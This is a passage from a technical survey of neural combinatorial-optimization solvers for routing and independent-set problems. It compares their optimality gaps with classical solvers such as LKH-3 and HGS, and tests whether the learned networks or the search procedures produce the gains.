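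To solve a new instance, the program runs the network once on random noise to get a heat map. It can then add a little noise to the result and run the network again, as many times as the user likes. With a single step and greedy decoding, the gap at 100 cities was 1.31%, compared with 20.20% for DIFUSCO. Five steps reduced the gap to 0.07%, while DIFUSCO's was still 1.16% after 100 steps.

The second stage is a search that uses the tour length directly:

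1. Partly corrupt the current tour, which gives each edge a probability p between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network on these probabilities and calculate the expected tour length, which is the sum of each edge's predicted probability times its length.
3. Calculate the gradient of this length with respect to each p, together with a term that discourages moving too far from the current tour.
4. Multiply each p by e^(−gradient), so edges that would lengthen the tour become less likely.
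5. Sample a corrupted tour from the new probabilities, run the network again and decode the result. Keep the shortest tour found.

For example, if an edge has p = 0.4 and a gradient of 0.5, p drops to 0.4 × 0.61 ≈ 0.24. The network's weights don't change during this search.

On 1,000-city instances, most of the improvement after the network's first answer came from search. Five network steps without search gave a gap of 6.29%. Five rounds of gradient search reduced it to 3.64%, and 2-opt reduced it further to 0.58%. Drawing four tours instead of one reduced the gap to 0.42% but took twice as long.

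A newer method improves solvers of this kind without retraining them. Zhang, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *PISG*, run the network twice at each step, once normally and once after replacing the edge gates in a middle layer with their average. The second run can no longer favour some neighbours over others in that layer. The method then exaggerates the difference:

guided score = normal score + s × (normal score − weakened score)

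With s = 2, an edge that scores 2.0 normally and 1.5 with weakened gates gets a guided score of 3.0. An edge that scores 1.8 normally and 1.9 with weakened gates gets 1.6. On average, the correction raised the scores of the two best edges at each city and lowered the others, which fits the requirement that a tour use exactly two edges at each city.

With greedy decoding and no local search, the method improved all four graph-network solvers tested, at every size from 50 to 1,000 cities. DIFUSCO's gap at 100 cities fell from 1.39% to 0.57%. Most of the benefit disappeared after 2-opt. For Fast T2T at 1,000 cities, the method removed only 4.5% of the remaining gap, which would reduce it from 0.58% to 0.55%. It seems 2-opt was already repairing most of the same mistakes.

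### How SIL and DRHG handle 10,000 cities

SIL is an attention-based solver that builds tours step by step. Ordinary attention compares every city with every other, so each layer makes 100 million comparisons for 10,000 cities. According to *Self-Improved Learning for Scalable Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), SIL uses attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of cities, so it can be trained directly on large instances.

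SIL trains its network by self-improvement, so it needs no labels from a classical solver for these instances. The network first builds a tour. The program then cuts out many stretches of it, and the network rebuilds them in parallel. The improved tours become the next training labels. SIL uses the same rebuilding procedure, with up to 1,000 rounds, to solve new instances, which is why its result at 10,000 cities improves from 4.06% in 6 minutes with greedy construction to the 1.82% in 5.2 hours shown in the table.

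DRHG also destroys and repairs parts of a tour, but it shrinks the problem before the repair. If the program breaks up one neighbourhood of a 10,000-city tour, the rest remains in a few long stretches. The order of the cities inside each stretch is fixed, so the network can treat the stretch as a single unit. *Destroy and Repair Using Hyper Graphs for Routing* (2025) explains that the size of the network's input therefore depends on how much of the tour is destroyed, not on the number of cities. This probably helps explain why a network trained on small instances did so well at 10,000 cities.

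### Capacitated routing under equal time limits

The survey's tests on random instances cover only the TSP. Thyssens and colleagues tested solvers on the CVRP in their 2025 study, which drew both training and test instances from fixed sets of locations. They used seven CVRP test sets, each with 128 instances of 100 customers, and gave learned and classical solvers the same time per instance, either 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds.

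All four learned solvers use attention. POMO and BQ build routes step by step, SGBS-EAS adds a beam search and keeps training POMO on the test instance, and NeuOpt learns which edges to exchange in a complete solution. POMO and BQ finished early, so a simple local search ran for the rest of their time. Every solver ran once, on a machine with a consumer graphics card and a laptop processor.

Learned solvers beat HGS on only one of the seven test sets. Its instances come from 10,000 locations, half of them in clusters, and every customer orders a single unit. The gaps below are relative to HGS, so a negative number means a shorter solution:

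| Solver | 0.7 s | 5 s | 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | −2.6% | −3.9% | −3.9% |
| SGBS-EAS | −2.6% | −2.5% | −4.2% |
| NeuOpt | 6.1% | 0.4% | −2.0% |
| BQ | 6.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| LKH-3 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The paper's text claims more than this, including a win for NeuOpt at all three time limits, but its own table doesn't support that.

Even the wins in the table are surprising, because HGS is normally very close to the best known solution on small instances. Here it had 50 seconds for 100 customers, and LKH-3, a very different program, came within 0.2% of its result. Both may have missed solutions that were 4% shorter, but the same pattern would appear if the programs had used different vehicle capacities or limits on the number of vehicles. Recalculating the length and loads of a few of POMO's solutions with a separate program would show which explanation is right.

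The comparison with LKH-3 is less odd and still favours the learned solvers. The best learned solver beat LKH-3 on six of the seven CVRP test sets at 0.7 seconds, and on three at both 5 and 50 seconds. These counts slightly overstate how well the learned solvers would do in practice, because the best one differs between test sets and a user would have to choose one in advance. On the TSP, only BQ beat LKH-3, by 0.01% on one test set at 0.7 seconds.

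Training on a company's own locations also did not consistently improve results. Thyssens and colleagues compared networks trained on the fixed locations with networks trained on new locations from the same kind of distribution, allowing 10 seconds per instance. Across three solvers and both problems, the networks trained on the fixed locations did better in 13 of 24 comparisons. On the CVRP test set with only 200 possible customers, where recurring customers should help most, POMO's gap was 1.35% when trained on the fixed locations and 0.45% when trained on new ones.

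### Road networks

On real roads, the way from A to B can be longer than the way back, and the shortest route may not be the fastest. Coordinates alone don't capture these differences. *RRNCO* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) describes a solver designed for data that includes them.

RRNCO starts with a vector for each location that mixes its coordinates with road distances to a sample of other locations, mostly near ones. A learned gate sets the proportions. Each location actually gets two vectors, one for its role as an origin and one for its role as a destination. The network then updates them with a layer that resembles attention but doesn't compare the vectors of two locations to find the weight between them:

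hᵢ′ = sig(qᵢ) ⊙ Σⱼ (exp(Aᵢⱼ + kⱼ) ⊙ vⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(Aᵢⱼ + kⱼ)

The division is position by position. The vector qᵢ comes from location i as an origin, while kⱼ and vⱼ come from location j as a destination. A small network computes Aᵢⱼ from the road distance, travel time and compass direction from i to j. Suppose the drive takes 4 minutes from A to B and 9 minutes back, and the network has learned to subtract 0.5 per minute. The factor exp(Aᵢⱼ) is then about 0.14 for B's message to A and 0.011 for A's message to B.

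RRNCO's encoder passes messages over a complete graph, but it is not strictly a graph convolution because the weights depend on learned functions of the road data. An attention-based decoder then builds the route step by step, with a built-in preference for nearby locations. RRNCO learns from reward with POMO's shared baseline, and training took about 24 hours on four data-centre GPUs.

For training and testing, Son and colleagues built maps of 100 cities around the world using OpenStreetMap and a program that calculates routes on it. Each map has a table of distances and a table of travel times between its locations. Drawing a subset of the locations gives a new instance almost instantly, so the network never runs out of training data. Training used 80 of the cities. These are the gaps and total times on new instances from the same 80:

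| Solver | TSP | CVRP | CVRP with time windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classical solver | 0%, 1.6 h | 0%, 7 h | 0%, 7 h |
| OR-Tools | 3.4%, 7 h | 4.1%, 7 h | 1.4%, 7 h |
| RRNCO | 1.8%, 23 s | 3.5%, 26 s | 3.7%, 52 s |
| MatNet (attention, reads distances) | 4.0%, 27 s | 7.3%, 30 s | not tested |
| POMO (attention, reads coordinates) | 34.2%, 10 s | 23.2%, 16 s | 12.6%, 18 s |
| GCN (graph convolutions) | not tested | 29.8%, 17 s | not tested |

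LKH-3 was the best classical solver for the TSP, and PyVRP, a specialized routing program, was the best for the other two problems. RRNCO was better than OR-Tools on the first two problems and worse on the third, which has time windows. It was also hundreds of times faster than the classical solvers, though the table doesn't show how good their solutions were after 30 seconds. In the cities left out of training, RRNCO's TSP gap rose only to 2.3%.

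Son and colleagues retrained MatNet and the GCN, but not POMO, on the road data, so POMO's large gaps are partly due to the wrong training data. In a separate experiment, MatNet's gap on the road TSPs was 111% after training on artificial asymmetric instances and 4.0% after training on road instances. The fairest comparison is therefore between RRNCO and the retrained MatNet, whose gaps were about twice RRNCO's. The GCN, a 2020 design that also uses edge data, did worse than POMO even though it was retrained. This result covers one older network on one problem, so it doesn't rule out graph convolutions for road data.

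Son and colleagues also tested RRNCO on a benchmark where travel times vary randomly and with the time of day. RRNCO found valid solutions for every instance in 0.2 seconds, with an average cost of 601.0. OR-Tools found valid solutions for only 24% of the instances in 1,000 seconds. An attention-based network that uses locations but no road data had a cost of 602.2, so RRNCO's special treatment of roads made almost no difference on this benchmark. The comparison left out PyVRP, the strongest classical solver in their CVRP tests.

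## Routing: results on larger and real instances

Real instances can differ from a solver's training data in the number of cities, their layout, or the rules of the problem. Papers often call success with any of these differences "generalization", but a solver can handle one well and another badly.

### Changing the number of cities

In their 2019 paper, Joshi and colleagues took networks trained on 20, 50 or 100 uniformly random cities and ran each of them at all three sizes. Their own network, which uses graph convolutions in the loose sense, had a beam of width 1,280. Kool and colleagues' attention network had 1,280 samples. These are the optimality gaps:

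| Network | Trained on | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutions | 20 | 0.10% | 34.46% | 69.95% |
| Graph convolutions | 50 | 38.46% | 0.26% | 65.39% |
| Graph convolutions | 100 | 28.68% | 30.49% | 2.11% |
| Attention | 20 | 0.08% | 1.78% | 22.61% |
| Attention | 50 | 0.35% | 0.52% | 2.95% |
| Attention | 100 | 3.78% | 2.33% | 2.26% |

Nearest neighbour, the rule of always driving to the closest unvisited city, has an optimality gap of 24.73% at 100 cities. The graph network trained on 20 cities had a gap nearly three times as large. The graph network trained on 100 cities also did worse than nearest neighbour at 20 cities, with a gap of 28.68% compared with 17.23%. Joshi and colleagues concluded that their networks had memorized patterns specific to one size.

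Graph convolutions are probably not the cause, because the two networks also differ in how they were trained and how they build a tour. In their follow-up on training methods, Joshi and colleagues kept step-by-step decoding but replaced the attention layers with graph convolutions, which made almost no difference. The training method mattered more. With greedy choice, attention networks trained on 20 cities had a gap of 32.3% at 100 cities after supervised training and 15.2% after reinforcement learning. With beam search, however, the supervised network trained on 50 cities did better at 100, with a gap of 1.8% against 2.8% for reinforcement learning.

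Sampling can even make transfer worse. The reinforcement-trained network's gap rose from 15.2% with greedy choice to 25.4% with the best of 1,280 samples. Joshi and colleagues saw the same effect on instances of up to 500 cities. They suspect that the network's probabilities become nearly equal for all cities, which makes the samples close to random. The attention network's 22.61% in the table also comes from sampling, and greedy choice would probably have given a smaller gap.

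Newer step-by-step solvers lose much less solution quality when the number of cities changes. On uniformly distributed cities, Ba and colleagues measured a gap of 0.35% at 100 cities and 2.29% at 1,000 for BQ, using the same network and greedy choice at both sizes. For LEHD, the gaps were 0.58% and 3.12%. L2R, which narrows down the candidates for the next city, had a gap of 4.49% at 1,000 cities and 4.82% at 10,000. Diffusion solvers still handle changes in size less well, according to *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, which retrains them at the larger size.

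### Changing the layout

Most training generators scatter cities evenly over a square, whereas real customers cluster in towns. Distorting uniform maps is one way to test a solver on other layouts. An "explosion", for example, pushes cities away from a random point and leaves a hole there. *Learning with Foresight* (2026) uses explosions and rotations to test a network trained to predict several upcoming stops at once.

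Companies' routing problems differ in more than layout. *MixRoute* (2026) notes that almost all earlier solvers used a single uniform distribution of customer demands, and that tests with time windows almost always drew those windows from the training distribution. It trains on one uniform distribution and tests on instances with varied coordinates, demands, vehicle capacity and time windows.

Instances in public libraries differ from the training data in both layout and size, but grouping them by size helps to separate the two effects. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Pattern Reinforcement for Vehicle Routing Problems*, compared solvers on TSPLIB instances this way, mostly using networks trained on instances of 100 uniformly distributed cities. POMO's gap was 1.67% on instances with up to 200 cities and 15.56% on those with 200 to 1,002. (Another table in the same paper gives 2.29%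 and 11.74%.) In Liao and colleagues' tests on 100 uniformly distributed cities, POMO's gap was 0.46%. The new layouts therefore seem to have added a percentage point or two to POMO's gap, and the larger size about ten more. BQ was much less sensitive to size, with gaps of 1.96% on the smaller instances and 3.29% on the larger ones.

This also means a solver's average gap on library instances depends heavily on which ones a paper includes. POMO's average gap was 7.4% on the TSPLIB instances above but 26.4% on the library set in *Learning with Foresight*. On that set, the average gap was 6.8% for LEHD and 6.4% for the paper's own method.

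Li, Lin and colleagues tested their networks on Set X, which has 100 CVRP instances with up to 1,000 customers. Their best network had an average gap of 5.87% and took 3.7 seconds per instance. HGS had a gap of 1.51% after 10 seconds and 0.17% after 19 minutes.

### A test on 338 library instances

Ba and colleagues' survey contains the broadest test of routing solvers on library instances. Its 228 TSP instances consist of 81 from TSPLIB, 27 national maps, 98 from chip design and 22 generated ones with clustered cities. The largest have close to 100,000 cities. The 110 CVRP instances are Set X and ten larger instances based on Belgian cities.

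All the learned solvers used published networks trained on uniformly distributed cities, without retraining. To compare them fairly, Ba and colleagues allowed only greedy decoding and disabled beam search, 2-opt and augmentation (solving rotated or mirrored copies of an instance and keeping the best result). Solvers that improve a complete tour could still run for their usual maximum number of rounds.

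An instance counted as a failure if the solver ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, took more than ten hours, or returned a solution with a gap above 100%. The table gives average gaps for the TSP over solved instances only.

| Solver | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 or more | All | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 228 |
| DRHG | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% | 1.71% | 228 |
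| SIL, with rebuilding | 0.80% | 2.58% | 4.55% | 2.47% | 228 |
| L2R | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% | 8.06% | 228 |
| Fast T2T | 10.46% | none solved | none solved | 10.46% | 45 |
| BQ | 5.00% | 19.03% | 52.00% | 14.02% | 164 |
| Random insertion | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% | 14.12% | 228 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% | 25.88% | 228 |
| GenSCO | 14.56% | 35.46% | 35.17% | 28.21% | 197 |

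Random insertion works like farthest insertion but takes the cities in random order. It needs about nine seconds even for the largest instances, so a learned solver that can't beat it has little practical value. Between 1,000 and 10,000 cities, random insertion was clearly better than BQ. BQ is narrowly ahead in the "All" column only because it failed on 46 of the 50 largest instances.

DRHG came closest to LKH-3, but on instances with fewer than 1,000 cities it took an average of 770 seconds, while LKH-3 found its best tour in 8 seconds.

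L2R shows most clearly how the layout of cities affects the gap at larger sizes. Its gap was 4% to 5% on uniform instances and roughly double that on library instances. Most of the increase probably comes from the layout, because L2R used greedy choice on both and size hardly affects its results on uniform instances.

GenSCO's gap was 0.0003% on 100 uniform cities and 14.56% on the smaller library instances. It used 2-opt on the uniform cities but was not allowed to on the library instances, so poor transfer does not explain the whole increase.

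Fast T2T's failures more likely came from a technical limit, such as memory, than from bad tours. Ba and colleagues tried five versions, trained on 50 to 10,000 cities. On the 69 smaller instances, their average gaps ranged from 10% to 44%, yet each version solved exactly 45, and none solved any larger instance. If bad tours had caused the failures, the number solved should have varied with the quality of the network.

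On the CVRP, ReLD had an average gap of 4.58% and solved 107 of the 110 instances, usually in less than a second. L2R solved all 110 with a gap of 8.48%. Nearest neighbour had a gap of 20.39%, and the classical heuristics HGS and AILS-II had gaps of 0.85% and 0.68%. SIL did well on the largest instances, as described earlier, but had a gap of 21.38% on instances with fewer than 1,000 customers. This network was trained on instances with 50,000 customers, but the training size doesn't explain the poor result, because a version trained on 1,000 customers had a gap of 23.67% on the smaller instances.

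Ba and colleagues think the solvers probably overfitted to narrow training data rather than reaching a fundamental limit of neural solvers. Their benchmark can't confirm this because it includes no networks retrained on more varied instances. In Son and colleagues' experiment, retraining MatNet on road data removed most of its gap on road instances, which supports the overfitting explanation. But better training data would not fix failures caused by memory or time limits.

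### FrontierCO's routing results

In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues let the learned solvers use their search procedures. The easy sets have 29 TSPs with 1,002 to 18,512 cities and 20 CVRPs with 200 to 483 customers. The hard sets have 19 TSPs, most of them much larger, and ten large Belgian CVRPs. These are the average primal gaps, with an asterisk where at least one failure counted as 100%:

| Solver | TSP, easy | TSP, hard | CVRP, easy | CVRP, hard |
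|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 (TSP), HGS (CVRP) | 0.03% | 2.89% | 0.11% | 6.74% |
| SIL | 2.51% | 21.34% | 10.90% | 11.35% |
| DIFUSCO | 4.19% | 69.04%* | not tested | not tested |
| LEHD | 10.23% | 76.84%* | 1.97% | 100%* |

Feng and colleagues highlight LEHD, which had a gap of 0.72% on a standard TSP benchmark in its original paper. Its gap here was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set. Switching to the primal gap does not explain the increase, because the primal gap is never larger than the usual one. Failures inflate the 77% figure, but the table marks none for the easy set.

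Feng and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between training and test instances, noting that earlier studies usually trained and tested at a single size. This explanation doesn't quite fit LEHD, because its original 0.72% gap was probably already measured on instances larger than those it was trained on. Ba and colleagues list an almost identical gap of 0.729% for LEHD on 1,000 uniform cities after 1,000 rounds of rebuilding, and they mark it as the result of a network trained on smaller instances. The likely causes are therefore the irregular layouts and the even larger sizes. The 10% gap looks reliable, since Ba and colleagues measured 10.87% for LEHD with rebuilding on their library instances of 1,000 to 10,000 cities.

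A network can run out of memory when it stores a number for every pair of cities. With 100,000 cities, a table of these numbers takes up 40 gigabytes at the usual 4 bytes per number, more than the card in Ba and colleagues' test could hold.

Time-outs mainly affect step-by-step solvers. For the largest instance, LEHD would have had to run its decoder 10 million times, and it produced no tour within the one-hour limit. In a separate test of fast settings, LEHD with greedy choice took 6 seconds for 1,002 cities and 4,767 seconds for 18,512, about 800 times as long for 18 times as many cities.

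The fast test also shows how unpredictable transfer can be. DIFUSCO's gap was 3.20% on an instance with 15,112 cities and 30.67% on one with 18,512, while LKH-3's was below 1.3% on both.

One machine-generated solver beat HGS on the hard CVRP set, with an average gap of 6.52% against 6.74% for HGS. A language model in the FunSearch system wrote the solver, which is a conventional local search rather than a neural network. Both solvers are probably well behind AILS-II, which did far better than HGS on nearly the same instances in Ba and colleagues' test.

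Feng and colleagues also tested RRNCO, the solver for road networks, on asymmetric TSPs from crane scheduling, robot motion planning, data compression and other applications. Its primal gap was 1.42% on instances with 131 cities and 15.46% on those with 323 to 932. LKH-3's gaps on the same two groups were 0.00% and 0.08%.

### Changing the rules

Delivery companies rarely face the plain CVRP. Some have several depots, some must also collect goods, and some use hired drivers who don't return to the depot (an "open" route). An ordinary CVRP network transfers less easily to such variants than to other instance sizes, because it has no input for constraints such as time windows.

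Since 2024, researchers have built networks that handle many routing variants by treating each one as a combination of attributes such as "open" and "time windows". They train the networks on some combinations and test them on others. MTPOMO and MVMoE cover 16 variants this way, and RouteFinder covers 48. Ba and colleagues caution that designers must list the attributes in advance, so such networks can at best handle new combinations of them. GOAL instead adds a small part for each problem to a shared network, so each new problem requires some training.

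In *URS*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one attention-based network on 11 routing problems with 100 nodes and tested it on 99 others without retraining. Every problem uses the same input format, in which each node has a position, six numbers (demand, prize, penalty, earliest arrival, latest arrival and service time) and five yes-or-no labels, such as "depot" or "pickup". Inputs that a problem doesn't use are set to zero. A small additional network takes a list of the inputs in use and generates the decoder's weights, so a new variant gets its own decoder without training.

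This doesn't remove all the manual work, because someone still has to write a mask for each new variant. The decoder also receives only the vehicle's remaining load, not, for example, the current time. Zhou and colleagues think this is why URS does worse than some competitors on problems it was trained on.

The gaps below are for instances with 100 customers, relative to a classical solver. ReLD-MTL is a version of ReLD trained on several variants.

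| Problem | In URS's training | URS | ReLD-MTL | MVMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVRP | yes | 1.81% | 1.42% | 1.65% |
| CVRP with time windows | yes | 6.13% | 4.56% | 4.90% |
| CVRP with several depots | no | 15.05% | 18.39% | 33.06% |
| Several depots, open routes, time windows | no | 26.05% | 33.55% | 51.57% |

URS transfers better than the other two, but routes that are 15% or 26% too long would be expensive to drive. On a milder test with 11 new CVRP variants, its average gap was 7.05%, compared with 2.74% on its training problems. Training on many problems also worsens results on familiar ones. On the TSP, the general version had a gap of 0.57%, compared with 0.08% for the same network trained only on the TSP. The main comparison leaves out RouteFinder, the broadest of the earlier attribute-based networks, because its training setup was too different.

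URS found better solutions than the classical solver on some new variants, for example by 1.47% on a capacitated pickup-and-delivery problem. The reference solutions for these variants were therefore not optimal, so the true gaps on other variants may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

URS performed better on larger problems than on problems with new rules. On problems with time windows, its gap stayed between 8.1% and 8.9% from 1,000 to 5,000 customers. MVMoE's gap rose from 47% at 1,000 customers to 140% at 4,000, and the model ran out of memory at 5,000. OR-Tools was worse than URS at 1,000 customers but better at every larger size.

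With backhauls, where vans also collect goods, URS beat PyVRP at all five sizes. At 1,000 customers its routes were 4.5% shorter, and it solved all 16 instances in 40 seconds, while PyVRP had 20 minutes. OR-Tools' routes were more than 20% longer than PyVRP's on the same instances, so this variant may be hard for general-purpose classical solvers, and learned solvers are most likely to be useful on such variants.

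*Enhancing Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing via Federated Learning* (2026) notes that general routing networks remain limited even after fine-tuning on an unseen variant. *FiLMMeD* (2026), which focuses on multi-depot problems, also finds that significant gaps remain. One difficulty is that a single network has to learn both what the variants share and what is specific to each. *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) aims to separate the two within one network, and reports improvements for several existing solvers without worse results on any variant.

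## Finding out whether the network or the search does the work

Many of the best routing results above, including Fast T2T's, came from a network followed by a search. A low gap therefore doesn't prove the network learned anything useful, because the search might have done as well from a much cruder starting point. One way to test this is to replace the network with something trivial, such as a short formula or random numbers, and run the same search for the same time.

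### Replacing the heat map with distances

Xia and colleagues ran this test on the guided k-opt search that UTSP, DIFUSCO and other solvers use to turn heat maps into tours. In place of the network they put SoftDist, a softmax over distances:

Φᵢⱼ = e^(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(−dᵢₖ/τ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between cities i and j, and the sum runs over all cities except i. The temperature τ sets how strongly the formula favours short edges. Suppose a city in a unit square has three neighbours, at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.0051, their scores are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. Doubling the temperature changes the scores to about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

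SoftDist has only one parameter to train, the temperature. For each problem size, Xia and colleagues ran the search on random instances with a range of temperatures and kept the one that gave the shortest tours. The chosen values were 0.0066 for 500 cities, 0.0051 for 1,000 and 0.0018 for 10,000. Each is roughly a third of the typical distance from a city to its nearest neighbour, so SoftDist applies nearly the same rule at every size.

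With the search's default settings, SoftDist had gaps of 1.44%, 2.20% and 3.13% at the three sizes. It beat the learned heat maps of UTSP, ATT-GCN (a supervised network) and DIMES (a GNN trained by reinforcement learning) at every size tested. Only DIFUSCO did better, with gaps of 0.51%, 1.18% and 2.77%. But DIFUSCO's heat maps took 1.7 to 3.6 times as long to produce as the search that used them took to run, while SoftDist produced its heat maps in less than a tenth of a second.

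Xia and colleagues also ran LKH-3 on the same processor for the same time as the search. The ratio they report between the two gaps implies that LKH-3's gap was about 0.01% for 500 cities, 0.09% for 1,000 and 0.9% for 10,000. DIFUSCO's gap was three times as large for 10,000 cities and more than ten times as large for 500 and 1,000, even though the comparison left out the time needed to produce its heat maps.

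### The reply from UTSP's developer

Min (2024), in *Comment on paper*, objected to how Xia and colleagues treated UTSP, a method Min had developed with Bai and Gomes. UTSP's reported time included reading and writing the heat-map files, while SoftDist's did not. Xia and colleagues also tuned SoftDist's temperature but tuned nothing for the other methods. In the experiment that used the UTSP paper's own search settings, UTSP had a gap of 1.65% at 1,000 cities and SoftDist had 1.73%, in almost the same time. Min concluded that the paper's main claim that a simple baseline can outperform complex networks no longer holds.

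The timing objection is good. Xia and colleagues list 3.35 minutes for UTSP's heat maps at 1,000 cities, but Min puts the network's share at one second, which would leave SoftDist with almost no speed advantage over UTSP. The conclusion about quality is too strong because it depends on one comparison. With the same settings at 500 cities, SoftDist was slightly ahead, with 1.03% against 1.09%, and with the default settings it was far ahead at both sizes.

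The same experiment included a heat map that gave every edge the same tiny value, and its results are a problem for both sides. This uninformative map had gaps of 1.06% at 500 cities and 1.85% at 1,000. UTSP's network improved on it by 0.2 percentage points at 1,000 cities and did slightly worse at 500. SoftDist improved on it by only 0.12 points at 500 cities and 0.03 at 1,000. Min's objections also do not affect the comparison with LKH-3, because that comparison counted only search time.

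### Tuning the search for every heat map

Min's complaint about unequal tuning applies to the search too, because settings that suit one heat map may work badly with another. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) therefore tunes the search separately for each heat map, on instances kept apart from the test set. The settings include how many neighbours the search considers for each city and how many edges it may exchange at once. With DIMES at 10,000 cities, the gap ranged from 4.86% with the best settings tried to 91.31% with the worst.

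The study adds another trivial heat map, built by counting how often an optimal tour goes from a city to its nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on. Each edge's score is the frequency for its rank. More than 94% of steps go to one of the five nearest cities. The study calls this heat map parameter-free, but the frequencies come from solved instances, so it is a very small supervised model.

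These are the gaps at 1,000 cities. The first two columns come from Xia and colleagues and the last from *Beyond the Heatmap*:

| Heat map | Default settings | UTSP's settings | Tuned for each heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | not tested | 1.85% | 1.16% |
| SoftDist | 2.20% | 1.73% | 0.80% |
| Neighbour frequencies | not tested | not tested | 0.85% |
| UTSP | 4.40% | 1.65% | 1.53% |
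| DIMES | 2.44% | 2.11% | 1.11% |
| ATT-GCN | 2.37% | 1.58% | 1.09% |
| DIFUSCO | 1.18% | 1.56% | 0.53% |

After tuning, DIMES and ATT-GCN were barely better than no heat map, and UTSP was worse. DIFUSCO's network contributed something, since its gap was about a third smaller than SoftDist's. At 10,000 cities, however, using the neighbour frequencies gave a gap of 2.13%, compared with 2.36% for DIFUSCO.

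The frequencies also transfer better to other sizes, because they hardly depend on the number of cities. Frequencies from 500-city tours still gave a gap of 2.13% at 10,000 cities, while DIFUSCO's gap rose to 5.27% when its network was trained on 500 cities. On all three kinds of clustered or distorted map, the frequencies did better at 500 and 10,000 cities, but DIFUSCO did better at 1,000.

### How the benefit depends on the search

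When a learned heat map only ties with a trivial one, the network may have learned nothing, or it may have identified good edges that the search would have found anyway. *HeatACO* (Lin, Mei and Zhang, 2026) separates these possibilities by adding learned heat maps to searches of different strength.

Their method is a form of ant colony optimization. In each of 5,000 rounds, 32 simulated "ants" build tours by random choices that favour short edges and edges from good earlier tours. The heat map adds a third factor, based on how far an edge's score exceeds the third-highest score at that city, because a tour uses only two edges per city. If the top three scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ratios are 3, 2 and 1, so only the first two edges get a bonus. Lin and colleagues ran the search with and without this factor, using the same settings, hardware and random seeds. The table shows the gap without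 a heat map, then with DIFUSCO's:

| Local search on each tour | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14% → 0.81% | 7.73% → 1.07% | 38.32% → 9.20% |
| 2-opt | 0.16% → 0.12% | 0.42% → 0.20% | 1.19% → 1.49% |
| 3-opt | 0.005% → 0.01% | 0.06% → 0.04% | 0.41% → 0.81% |

DIFUSCO's heat map clearly contains useful information, since it removed most of the gap when there was no local search. With 2-opt, there was much less left to gain. At 10,000 cities, all three heat maps tested made the 2-opt results worse on all 16 instances. Lin and colleagues attribute this to local search already finding the edges that the heat map would have suggested. That explains why the heat maps didn't help, but not why they made the results worse. Perhaps the heat map also makes the ants' tours more alike, leaving local search less variety to work with.

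Changing the search helped more than most of the networks did. At 1,000 cities, the ant colony with 2-opt and no heat map had a gap of 0.42%, smaller than every gap in the earlier table, including that of DIFUSCO with a tuned search. It used a similar amount of processor time.

FrontierCO provides some evidence that the network improves results. On the easy TSP set, Feng and colleagues measured an average primal gap of 4.19% for DIFUSCO with greedy decoding followed by 2-opt, compared with 20.09% for 2-opt alone. They conclude that the network contributes meaningfully, but note that such gains usually come on top of relatively weak algorithms. LKH-3 had a gap of 0.03% on the same instances. In a similar test on a facility-location problem, learned branching reduced the gap of the exact solver SCIP from 6.50% to 3.22%, while Gurobi's gap was 0.00%.

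The 16-point difference probably overstates what DIFUSCO's network contributes. A primal gap of 20.09% corresponds to a usual gap of about 25%, but random insertion without local search had gaps of only 15% to 16% in Ba and colleagues' tests on library instances of similar size. A more informative test would run DIFUSCO's greedy decoder on SoftDist's scores and then apply the same 2-opt.

### Independent sets

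A network has little to add in the TSP because distance is already such a good guide, but it might help more with problems on graphs without coordinates. A common test is the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them. If nodes are orders and edges join orders that can't travel in the same van, the solution is the largest group of orders that one van can take. The problem is NP-hard, and the usual classical heuristic is the program KaMIS.

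Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, examined a well-known 2018 solver in which a GCN, in the strict sense, guides a tree search by scoring every node. The solver also uses local search and reduction, both taken from KaMIS. Reduction shrinks the graph without losing the best solution. For example, a node with only one neighbour can always go into the set.

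With both techniques switched on, random scores worked as well as the GCN's. On 500 hard graphs of about 1,300 nodes, the search found sets averaging 426.25 nodes with the trained network and 426.48 with random scores. The random version also used a better rule for choosing which partial solution to extend, so the two runs differed in more than their scores. Results were almost as close on the other datasets in the main comparison. With both techniques switched off, random scores did slightly worse than the GCN on small random graphs. But even with the GCN, that version of the search solved only 2 of the 500 hard graphs in the time allowed, although the network had trained on graphs of the same kind.

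The result was different for Learning What to Defer (LwD), a solver trained by reinforcement learning that decides on several nodes at a time. When Böther and colleagues replaced its GNN with random numbers, its solutions became noticeably worse.

A related dispute concerns a solver that Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published in 2022. It trains a two-layer GCN on the graph to be solved, using an objective function instead of labels, and can handle a million nodes. They reported that it matched or beat existing solvers, but their comparison for independent sets used only one slow approximation algorithm. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared it with a simple greedy rule that repeatedly picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, then deletes it and those neighbours. On random graphs where every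 node has five neighbours, the greedy sets were 6% larger. At a million nodes, the greedy rule running on a laptop was more than 10,000 times as fast.

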